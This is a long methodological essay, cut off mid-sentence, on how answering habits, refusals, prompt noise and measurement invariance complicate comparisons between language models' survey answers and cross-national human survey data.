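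*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) reports how business students in 16 countries rated the importance of 18 job features on a five-point scale. On average, 67.9% of answers were a 4 or 5, 10.3% were a 1 or 2, 21.2% were the midpoint and 28.2% were an endpoint. Many of the high ratings are surely sincere, since few students would consider friendly colleagues or a secure job unimportant. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how students habitually use the scale, but all four shares differed significantly between countries.

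The labels on a scale can produce similar differences. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people rated how strong such labels sound. "Good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87 in English, but their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. A Japanese respondent may therefore avoid the top option because its label is stronger than the English one.

National response habits also seem to depend on the questionnaire. In Research Live's *Lost in translation?*, a trade report on 20,000 people in 10 countries, Brazilians and Mexicans gave extreme answers most often and Japanese much less often, which fits the earlier results. But Chinese respondents came just behind Indians and Russians, although Harzing had found few extreme answers in China. In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) found that national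 differences in response style varied with the question format.

*Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) found a general style in answers to factual questions, ranging from more extreme answers to more midpoints and agreement. Its pattern across countries resembled the one He and van de Vijver had found earlier for attitude questions. The tendency towards extremes was stronger in less developed countries and among people with less education, so it could easily be mistaken for a difference between Western and non-Western values.

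### How a habit creates a regional gap

Put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and let agreement be 1 minus the distance between a person's answer *u* and a model's answer *v*. Now take a model that answers at random, with every point on the scale equally likely. Its average distance from the person is

$$\int_0^1|u-v|\,dv=\frac{u^2+(1-u)^2}{2}$$

so its average agreement is

$$1-\frac{u^2+(1-u)^2}{2}=\frac{3}{4}-\left(u-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

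This gives an agreement score of 0.75 for a person at the midpoint and 0.50 for a person at either endpoint. The score is higher for people who choose the middle, even though the model's answers reflect no views. On a question with five evenly spaced options, the scores are 0.70 and 0.50.

If a model always answers at the midpoint, its agreement with a person whose answer is *u* on a 0–1 scale is 1 − |*u* − ½|. This is 1.0 if the person also answers at the midpoint and 0.5 if they answer at an endpoint.

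Suppose that 60% of people in country A choose the midpoint and 20% choose each endpoint, while in country B 20% choose the midpoint and 40% choose each endpoint. The average answer is 0.5 in both.

| Model | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Always at the midpoint | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Always at the same endpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

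A hypothetical respondent who always picks the midpoint can serve as a baseline that holds no opinion. If the baseline's answers are closer to those of Swedes than to those of Bulgarians, a language model could show the same gap without sharing any Swedish values. Wightman and colleagues used this baseline in their European study.

Subtracting the baseline's gap from the model's would be a mistake. In the table, a model that always picks the same endpoint has no gap, and subtracting 0.20 would create one. The baseline also does not separate habit from opinion, because people in B may really hold stronger opinions. Where most people in both countries lean the same way, the baseline will be closer to the country with the milder views.

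### Answers that people polish or hide

*Socially desirable answering* means giving the answer that makes a good impression. *Concealment* means hiding a view because revealing it could bring punishment or ostracism. Both depend on what the question is about, whereas a habit of agreeing does not. Someone who wants to seem fair-minded will agree that women make good leaders and disagree that men make better ones, just as a sincere egalitarian would.

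An interviewer's presence probably makes both problems worse, so they may be larger in the regions where the World Values Survey interviewed people face to face. Onlookers may matter too, since He and van de Vijver found a stronger tendency towards extreme answers when a third person was present.

A *list experiment* estimates how many people hold a risky view without revealing which respondents hold it. Researchers ask one random group how many of four harmless statements they agree with. They ask a second group the same question about those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "Homosexuality can be justified." If the averages are 2.10 and 2.35, about 25% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 5% say so when asked directly, many people are probably hiding their view.

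The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they count the others. It also needs large samples. With 600 people per group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the 95% confidence interval around that 25% runs from about 14% to 36%. The method gives one percentage per country, so it cannot correct an individual's answer.

When respondents choose answers that make them look good, researchers can instead ask which of two equally flattering statements describes them better. People in different countries admire different things, so researchers need to match the pairs separately in each country.

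### Judging oneself against the neighbours

People often answer questions about themselves by comparing themselves with those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the *reference-group effect* and illustrate it with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches will feel a little tall where men average 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 will feel a little short where men average 6 feet. The shorter man will therefore give his own height a higher rating than the taller man gives his.

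Heine and colleagues applied this to the belief that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans. Of 76 comparisons from earlier studies, 42 supported the belief and 34 went against it, which is no better than chance. Yet 14 academics who specialised in Japan sided with the belief on all 23 items of a standard questionnaire.

They then questioned 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person rated their own independence and interdependence (concern for harmony and obligations to others) three times, each time with different instructions about whom to compare themselves with.

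| Comparison | Independence | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| None given | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
| With people in the other country | Canadians higher, by more | Japanese higher |
| With people in their own country | No difference | Canadians higher |

The participants may have been repeating stereotypes about the other country. To rule this out, Heine and colleagues looked at groups within one country, whose members presumably compare themselves with similar people. European-Canadians scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than Asian-Canadians, though the differences were small. Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese on both.

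Other evidence goes against the reference group effect. Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, examined how people in three international datasets rated their own social and economic status. These ratings rose strongly with national wealth, which should not happen if people compared themselves only with their compatriots. Kusano and Jami conclude that most people read the scale in the same absolute way everywhere.

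That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation cannot detect a partial effect. Suppose people subtract a fraction *r* of their country's average when they rate themselves. A true difference of *d* between two countries then shrinks to (1 − *r*)*d*. If *r* is 0.5, every difference is half its true size, but ratings could still correlate perfectly with wealth. Status may also be easy to compare across countries, because people can see on television how rich other countries are. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness did not track countries' average self-ratings, but did track what people believed about national character.

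The effect should matter most when people describe themselves, as on scales of independence. It matters less for a question about whether divorce is justifiable, because that question asks about an act. Where the effect occurs, it tends to hide differences between countries, so it could also hide part of a model's Western lean.

### Statements that point both ways

The best protection against acquiescence is to include statements on both sides of an issue. The World Values Survey's three statements about equality between men and women all favor men, so people who agree out of habit look less egalitarian than they are.

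Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of person *i* to item *j* as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ the attitude, *b* the person's habit and ε random error. The sign *k* is +1 for a statement in favour of the attitude and −1 for one against it. If *F* and *R* are the person's average answers to the two kinds of statement, then

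$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2}\qquad\qquad \hat b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

In an invented example, people in countries A and B and a language model all have a true score of 4 on a five-point scale of attitudes towards equality. Only people in B tend to agree regardless of the question, which adds 0.8 to each of their answers.

| | Statement for equality | Statement against | Estimated attitude | Estimated habit |
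|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Country B | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Model | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 0 |

On the statement against equality alone, the model matches A exactly and is 0.8 points from B. The estimated attitudes show no gap. But averaging the distances measured on each statement still gives 0.8 for B, so balanced statements help only if the answers are combined before the distance is measured.

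The formula assumes that the habit adds the same amount to both kinds of answer, but this assumption fails near the end of the scale. If the habit in B were 1.5, the answer in favour would stop at 5 instead of reaching 5.5, and the estimated attitude would fall to 3.75. Reversed statements can also confuse people, especially if they contain a "not". The method does not correct for extreme responding or polished answers, because these move the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, as a real attitude does.

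A more flexible version adds the habit to the factor model. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, explain that researchers can treat response styles as latent traits, much like attitudes. For acquiescence, the model becomes

$$x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+s_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where the *style factor s* raises every answer by the same amount. The loadings are positive for statements in favour and negative for those against. If they all had the same sign and size, the data could not separate *s* from the attitude. The cost of this method is a longer questionnaire and another assumption, usually that habit and attitude are unrelated within a country. The three choice items all point the same way, so they cannot support such a model on their own.

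### Using a person's other answers

If a survey has no reversed statements, researchers can build a *style index* from unrelated questions. They might take 30 questions on 30 topics, calculate the share of each person's answers that were endpoints, and remove the part of the attitude score that this share predicts. The questions need to be varied enough that no real opinion affects the answers to all of them. The 18 job features would make a poor index of agreement, because people who want a lot from a job would seem to agree out of habit. The findings of Reynolds and colleagues also suggest that a habit measured on one format may not apply to another.

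*Centring* requires no extra questions. Researchers subtract each person's average across all items from each answer, and sometimes divide by the standard deviation of that person's answers:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\bar x_i}{s_i}$$

Here *s* is that standard deviation. Suppose one person rates security, tradition and freedom at 6, 4 and 2, and another rates them at 7, 5 and 3. After centring, and before any division, both have the scores 2, 0 and −2. This correction is right if the second person just tends to choose higher numbers, but if that person cares more about all three values, centring has removed a real difference.

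Harzing and colleagues cite advice to standardise only when a questionnaire covers many constructs, because a person's average answer is then unlikely to reflect any single attitude. Even then, standardised scores show only how much a person values one thing relative to others. Researchers could use them to test whether a model ranks freedom above tradition as Swedes do, but not whether it values freedom as much as Swedes do.

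### Changing the question

*Anchoring vignettes*, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, describe the same imaginary people for every respondent to rate. For example, a survey might describe a woman who chose her career against her parents' wishes but consults them before any large purchase. Suppose Japanese respondents rate her independence at 8 and Canadians rate it at 5, while both groups rate their own at 6. Despite their equal self-ratings, the Japanese respondents see themselves as less independent than her, while the Canadians see themselves as more independent.

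In the simplest correction, researchers record only whether people rate themselves below, level with or above each vignette. This corrects for any habit that affects people's ratings of themselves and of the vignettes alike, including comparing with the neighbours. A language model can rate the same vignettes, which makes its answers comparable with people's.

The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the woman as for themselves, and that everyone sees the same amount of independence in her. The second assumption fails if readers in one country see her choice of career as selfishness. Each vignette also takes up interview time and needs its own translation. Vignettes suit self-ratings better than moral judgements, and researchers cannot add them to a completed survey.

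*Ranking* prevents acquiescence and extreme responding, because people put options in order instead of rating them. Harzing and colleagues gave MBA students short management problems with seven solutions each and asked for the best three. The students' answers grouped countries largely as earlier research on culture had, with Canada closest to Ireland, Britain and the United States. When the same students rated job features, Canada came out closest to Portugal. The two tasks differed in topic as well as format, so format may not explain the whole difference in results. Rankings also share the main weakness of centring, because they show people's priorities but not how strongly they hold them.

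Adding answer options is a milder remedy. With seven options instead of five, midpoint answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and endpoint answers from 28.2% to 23.2%, and countries differed less in how often they used each. Part of the drop is automatic, since random answers would hit an endpoint 40% of the time with five options and 29% with seven. Relative to chance, endpoint answers became more common. The balance between agreement and disagreement hardly changed.

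### When a correction removes culture

All these corrections treat answering habits as error, but a habit can be part of the culture that researchers want to measure. Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017) describe agreeing as part of staying in harmony with one's group, and report that it is more common in collectivist and hierarchical cultures. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* (2016) relates agreeing and extreme answers to how people in different cultures think about the self.

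Correcting for how people use answer scales can remove real differences. If countries' true attitudes correlate with an index of response style at *r*, removing everything the index predicts also removes a share *r*² of the true variation between countries. At a correlation of 0.6, that is 36%, even if response style affected none of the answers.

The link between answering habits and culture may be partly an artefact, because scores for collectivism and hierarchy also come from questionnaires. Harzing and colleagues discuss GLOBE, a large study of culture and leadership. Its dimensions correlated with those of other studies in a way that suggested acquiescence when they used agree-or-disagree questions, but not when they asked people to choose between opposites such as "tough" and "tender".

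Whether to correct therefore depends on what the study measures. A habit of agreeing is a source of error in a study of attitudes to divorce, but it could be part of what a study of deference is trying to measure. If a researcher cannot explain why the habit should be unrelated to the attitude, the safest course is to report the regional gap with and without the correction. Data on behaviour can help decide which result to trust. If corrected scores for independence are better than raw scores at predicting where young adults choose their own careers, the correction has probably removed more error than culture.

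### The answering habits of language models

Language models have answering habits of their own. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether they tend to agree, as people do. The study used five models, all much older than the leading models of December 2026: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o (August 2024). They answered 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a sentence defines a term.

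Each question came in five forms. The neutral form offered two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree …?" and "Do you disagree …?". The models had to reply in one word, and every question started a new conversation. A model with a habit of agreeing would give answers equivalent to the first label more often in the reworded forms than in the neutral one.

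In English, the opposite happened. Changing the neutral form to a plain yes-or-no question increased answers equivalent to the second label, now "no", by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. "Do you agree" raised them by 29% to 187%, and "Don't you agree" by 21% to 148%. Nearly all differences were statistically significant. The German and Polish results also changed with the wording, but without a clear pattern. For example, after switching to the plain yes-or-no form, GPT-4o gave the answer equivalent to "no" less often in German and more often in Polish.

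Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence is the "disagree" form, where "no" means accepting the statement. Four of the five models said "no" more often in that form than they chose the second label in the neutral form. But "no" in the "disagree" form corresponds to the first label, so it should be compared with the first label in the neutral form. This table gives the number of English answers equivalent to the first label.

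| Model | Neutral | "Is it …?" | "Do you agree …?" | "Do you disagree …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 |

GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times in the last column, whereas consistent answers would have included 2,129. All five models answered "no" there less often than consistency would require, which contradicts a general preference for the word. In the English results, answers shifted away from the first label in every reworded form.

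The neutral form may be part of the cause, because it listed that label first. On one task about limits to liability, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first label for nearly every clause, although it was correct for only half. With the plain yes-or-no question, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. Braun's study shows convincingly that wording changes the answers, but not that models prefer "no". It also used only one wording per form, and questions about legal texts have right answers, unlike questions about values.

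Later studies suggest that the direction depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no", including current ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures such a bias by asking whether an act is wrong and whether it is acceptable:

$$\beta=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong?})+P(\text{yes}\mid\text{acceptable?})-1$$

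A model that says "yes" 20% of the time to both a question and its reverse has a β of −0.6. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B behaved much like this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), saying "yes" to 15–20% of questions about whether an action was wise and, in most cases, to 9–26% when the question was reversed.

An apparent bias towards "no" can be a bias towards whichever option comes second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the effects of the model's verdict, the answer word and the word's position in 1.35 million trials with ten leading models. The biases were widespread but took a different form in each model, so no single correction will suit them all.

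Rating scales have the same problem. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of statements indicating a trait and statements indicating its opposite. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of statement agreed less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that answering habits account for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people.

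These percentages describe differences between models, so even small habits would produce high percentages if all the models had similar traits. But the habits were also larger in models than in people. Across personality and risk questionnaires, their average size was 0.48 for models with downloadable weights and 0.23 for ten proprietary models tested in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a larger audit, found that models also avoid the ends of the scale.

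Reversed statements do not reveal when answers are chosen to look good, either in models or in people. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models invented personalities to play. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers shifted strongly towards what sounds good. When the models had to choose between equally desirable statements, the shift was much smaller and their answers still largely reflected the intended personalities.

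In the equality example, a model with the same answering habit as people in B would match their raw answers exactly and differ from A's by 0.8, although all three share the same attitude. Researchers can estimate the model's habit by giving it every item worded in both directions, even if the survey used only one. They should also check that the model doesn't reverse the answer scale. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that a model ranked countries backwards on some European Social Survey items, and considers misread reversed scales a possible cause. Correcting people's survey answers is harder because they responded years ago and usually saw each statement worded in only one direction.

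## Checking that a model's answers can be compared with people's at all

A language model can have no attitude for a survey to measure, even if it has no tendency to agree with survey statements. When survey researchers doubt a questionnaire, they ask the same people again to see whether their answers hold, and they check whether answers to related questions are consistent. Researchers have now run both checks on language models, and many models fail at least one. This limits what we can conclude from a regional gap, even when the human data are flawless.

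### Noise within a model

Nguyen and Ahmad had each of their twelve models answer the ten questions of the cultural map under 30 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a question. The prompts combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. The researchers also repeated one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. For model *m* and question *q*, their *noise-to-signal ratio* is

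$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{models}}(q)}$$

The ratio adds the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. If these are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.6, so we can learn little from a single answer about how this model differs from the others.

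After refusals, 117 of the 120 model-question pairs were usable. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for GPT-4o-mini, although both models come from OpenAI and answered the same prompts. Steadier answers were not necessarily more believable. GPT-4o-mini's median ratio was zero, yet its position was about 3 map units from GPT-4o's.

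Mistral-7B had the largest shift, moving 2.4 map units when the tone changed. That is comparable to the distance between actual countries on the map, which the researchers calibrated using 88 countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

The count of 49 depends on how the ratio combines the noise. Nguyen and Ahmad add the sources of variation directly, as an upper bound. The usual formula for independent sources takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 in the example and a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.6, so fewer pairs would fail. The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging over 30 prompts would make the noise about five times smaller, as long as the prompts are a fair sample of possible wordings. Averaging would not help if all 30 shared a tone that pushes the answers one way.

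A bigger problem is that the signal Nguyen and Ahmad call cultural is the spread between models, and the formula uses no data from any country. Adding a few models with extreme answers might have doubled the spread in the example to 1.0, which would have halved the ratio to 0.8 with no change in the model under test. And if all twelve models gave nearly the same permissive answer, even small variations in a model's answers would produce a high ratio, although all twelve might be clearly closer to Swedes than to Jordanians. The ratio is useful for telling models apart, but it does not show which country a model resembles.

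### Noise compared with the distance between countries

For that question, the noise has to be set against the countries' answers. On a single item, a model is nearer to country A than to country B whenever its answer lies on A's side of the midpoint between the two countries' mean answers. Prompt noise can reverse the result only by carrying the answer across that midpoint, so the useful number is

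$$z=\frac{\left|\bar m-\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar x_A+\bar x_B)\right|}{\sigma_m}$$

where *m̄* is the model's average answer and σ<sub>m</sub> its standard deviation across prompts and seeds.

Suppose people in A answer 7 on average and people in B answer 3, so the midpoint is 5. A model that averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5 has a *z* of 2.7. If its answers follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of prompts would put it closer to B. We can be less sure that a model averaging 5.5 is closer to A, even if its standard deviation is only 0.5, because its *z* is 1 and 16% of prompts would put it closer to B.

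The same reasoning applies to the cultural map. GPT-4o, which Tao and colleagues placed next to Finland, would have to move about 2 units straight towards Jordan to be equally far from both countries. A shift as large as Mistral-7B's would be just enough if it went in exactly that direction, but friendly and combative prompts moved the average model the other way, towards self-expression and secular values. Prompt noise is therefore unlikely to put GPT-4o closer to Jordan than to Finland. It could easily change which country is nearest, since Andorra was only 0.01 units further from GPT-4o than Finland.

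Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used the variation between countries as a baseline. They took 180 questions with four answer options from the collection of Durmus and colleagues and scaled the answers from 0 to 1. The standard deviation across 15 countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between adjacent options. They then put the same questions to five models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large). They varied whether the options ran from most to least important or the reverse, and whether the models replied with a number or with the text of the option.

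These changes don't alter a question's meaning, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114. A shift matters only when it crosses a midpoint, so this doesn't show that the format creates a regional gap of that size. But the countries are so close together that a shift can easily cross one.

### When the format decides the result

Ratings from a practical task can be just as sensitive to format as answers to direct questions about values. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters as if screening job applicants. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted the average preference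 on power distance by only 0.015. Stable ratings on one dimension therefore don't show that ratings on another are stable.

Offering a neutral option can make a model's preference disappear. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

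The ranking may reflect a very slight preference rather than an artefact. A person with such a preference would also choose the neutral option when it was available and reveal the preference when it was not. The safer reading is that the forced scale cannot show how strong a preference is, and may turn a negligible one into a full ranking. For comparisons with survey data, the practical rule is to give the model the options that respondents had, because people's answers also depend on whether there is a midpoint.

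Whether a model has to pick an option can matter even more. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models the ten questions behind the cultural map. Each model answered as a 52-year-old married, educated, upper-middle-class man from New York, Berlin or Dhaka. The questions came in four formats: with the usual options, with the options in reverse order, as open questions where the model was told to take a clear stance, and as open questions where it was invited to answer freely. GPT-4o then assigned each open answer to a point on the survey's scale. GPT-4o's choices matched those of two of the researchers in about 96% of 200 checked cases.

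Their score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for near misses. The table shows the regional gap, calculated from their English results as the score for the United States minus the score for Bangladesh.

| Model | Usual options | Reversed options | Open, clear stance | Open, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −25 | 1 | −17 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | −18 | −3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −31 | −30 | 2 | −3 |
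| Mistral Large 2 | −10 | −26 | −18 | −30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13 | −16 | −8 | −8 |

For three of the five models, the gap changes sign with the format. GPT-4o looks much better at answering for the man from Dhaka with the usual options, but reversing them removes the difference. With only ten questions, one answer that jumps from one end of a scale to the other changes the score by ten points. Reversing a numerical scale also partly tests whether a model follows the new labels. A model that overlooks them and answers 9 for "rarely justifiable" is scored on the wrong side of the scale.

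Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a culture better when they can answer freely. In the English results, one of the two open formats scored highest in 10 of 15 combinations of model and country, compared with about half expected by chance. All five models did best in an open format for the United States, but only two did for Bangladesh. The Bengali results cannot confirm or refute the conclusion because three of the four columns repeat the English figures for Bangladesh, shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error.

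### Refusals

Models do not refuse questions at random. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, refused the question on national pride. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so leaving them out can hide a regional gap.

Suppose a model's agreement with country A is 0.9 on each of ten questions. Its agreement with country B is also 0.9 on eight of them, but 0.4 on the two about homosexuality and abortion. Average agreement with B is then 0.8, so the gap between the countries is 0.1. If the model refuses to answer those two questions and the researcher averages the other eight, the gap is zero.

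Filling in the missing answers is no better. If researchers record a refusal as an answer that never varies, the model's most evasive responses count as its most stable. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad used a midpoint answer for the question AceGPT was missing. This put the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They do not endorse the result, because they had supplied one of the ten answers themselves.

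Rewording a question to get past a refusal can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT refused to answer the survey's wording. The reworded question was the noisiest in the set, and they went back to the original.

When a model refuses some questions, researchers can instead report bounds on how much closer it is to one country than to another. Whatever answer the model would have given, the difference between its distances from two countries cannot exceed the distance between the countries. Suppose a model answers eight questions and refuses two, and countries A and B differ by 4 points on each refused ten-point question. On Wightman and colleagues' score, each refused question could favour either country by up to 0.4. If the answered questions show an average gap of 0.02 in favour of A, the average gap over all ten lies between 0.06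 in favour of B and 0.10 in favour of A, so the data do not show which country the model is closer to.

Refusals can also depend on the country in the prompt. When Kabir and colleagues let models answer freely, 7% of the answers for the United States and 5% of those for Germany took no position that could be placed on the scale, mostly on God and abortion. There were no such answers for Bangladesh or the Philippines. Kabir and colleagues think this reflects the values of secular societies that leave such matters to the individual. That may be part of it, but Germans and Americans did answer these questions when surveyed, or neither country would have a place on the map. The models may equally be falling back on their usual caution when they answer for a Western country. Either way, averaging the remaining answers compares countries on different sets of questions, so researchers should report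 the refusal rate for each question and each country in the prompt.

### Whether the answers hang together

A model can give stable answers to every question and still combine them in ways that people do not. In most countries, people who think religion should play a larger part in public life are also more likely to think mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether models reproduce such links between answers.

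The study put 143 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to four small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, in English, German and Czech. Each model went through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, many times over, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent. The next step is to correlate the answers to every pair of questions, across people in a country and across conversations with a model. This gives two tables of correlations, *R*<sub>c</sub> and *R*<sub>m</sub>. The *self-correlation distance* is, apart from a scaling factor,

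$$d(R_m,R_c)\propto\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}\big(r^{m}_{jk}-r^{c}_{jk}\big)^2}$$

where *r*<sub>jk</sub> is the correlation between questions *j* and *k*. It is zero if the answers are connected in the same way, whatever their level.

The study also compares countries with each other to show how much populations normally differ. The distance between countries ranged from 0.64 for China and Iran to 0.95 for the United States and Iran, while the distance between models and countries ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Even the best model's structure differed more from every country's than the American structure differed from the Iranian one.

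Mistral 7B had the best average agreement but did poorly on this measure. It came closest to American averages when it reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers at random, as is normal for chatbots. Its mean squared difference from those averages was 0.022, about the difference between two Western countries, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, as if a single type of person had answered all the questions in each conversation. Llama 3 was further from the American averages, at 0.059, but its correlation structure was closer, at 1.29.

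| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B and the United States | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B and the United States | 0.059 | 1.29 |

The procedure also mattered a great deal here. Always taking Mistral's most probable next word, instead of sampling, raised its difference from the American averages from 0.022 to 0.188, far more than the difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends at least 100 sampled answers per question, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.

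Some of the distance between models and people may be an artefact. Correlations from a small sample are noisy, and noise adds to the distance. With 100 conversations, a true correlation of zero typically comes out about 0.1 above or below zero, compared with 0.03 for a country sample of 1,200 people. A fairer baseline would use random samples of people the same size as the sample of conversations. A model's input also includes its earlier answers in the same conversation, so it may be keeping its later answers consistent with them. People in interviews do this too, but they can't reread their earlier answers.

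### Models as one more group in an invariance test

Correlations cannot show whether a model and a population are at the same level on a construct. For that, the model would have to pass the same test as a country. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, spell out the condition, using a definition by the statistician William Meredith:

$$F(X\mid\xi,\,g)=F(X\mid\xi)$$

Here *X* is the set of answers, ξ is the construct and *g* is the group. Respondents with the same position on the construct should be equally likely to give any particular set of answers, whether they are people or language models.

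A factor model needs respondents who differ from one another, and it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent when a language model answers the survey. Researchers can treat repeated answers from one model as a population, have one model imitate many described people, or treat each of many models as one respondent. These choices test different things. If repeated answers vary only because of random sampling, the variation may have nothing to do with attitudes. If the respondents are different models, the result describes models as a group and does not validate any single model's score.

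Sühr and colleagues examined 100 sets of answers from GPT-4 to a personality questionnaire. For people, the statement about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for 6%. They had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

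In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) tried to compare three GPT models with 365 British adults, but problems with the models' answers stopped them before they could test for invariance. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model to a questionnaire on six personality traits and a second one on traits such as sadism. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some items never varied, which ruled out factor analysis. On the second questionnaire, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had too little in common to support any factor. On the first, the expected factor model gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4.

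When the researchers instead derived a structure from the data, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Those items share only the direction of their wording, so the factor probably reflects an answering habit. The personality questionnaire was an imperfect basis for comparison, because its expected structure also fitted the British answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.75. Even so, the items grouped sensibly in people's answers but not in the models'.

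GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than the British sample on sadistic cruelty. But its sadism scores tended to rise with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, against −0.33 in people), so it is hard to believe that either score means the same for the model as for a person. Without this check, readers could easily have taken the higher average as evidence that the model was crueler than people.

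These models are long out of date. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) audited 37 newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work, so the audit concerns work psychology, not values. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and role, and answered the questions as if it were each person.

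The audit compared factor loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

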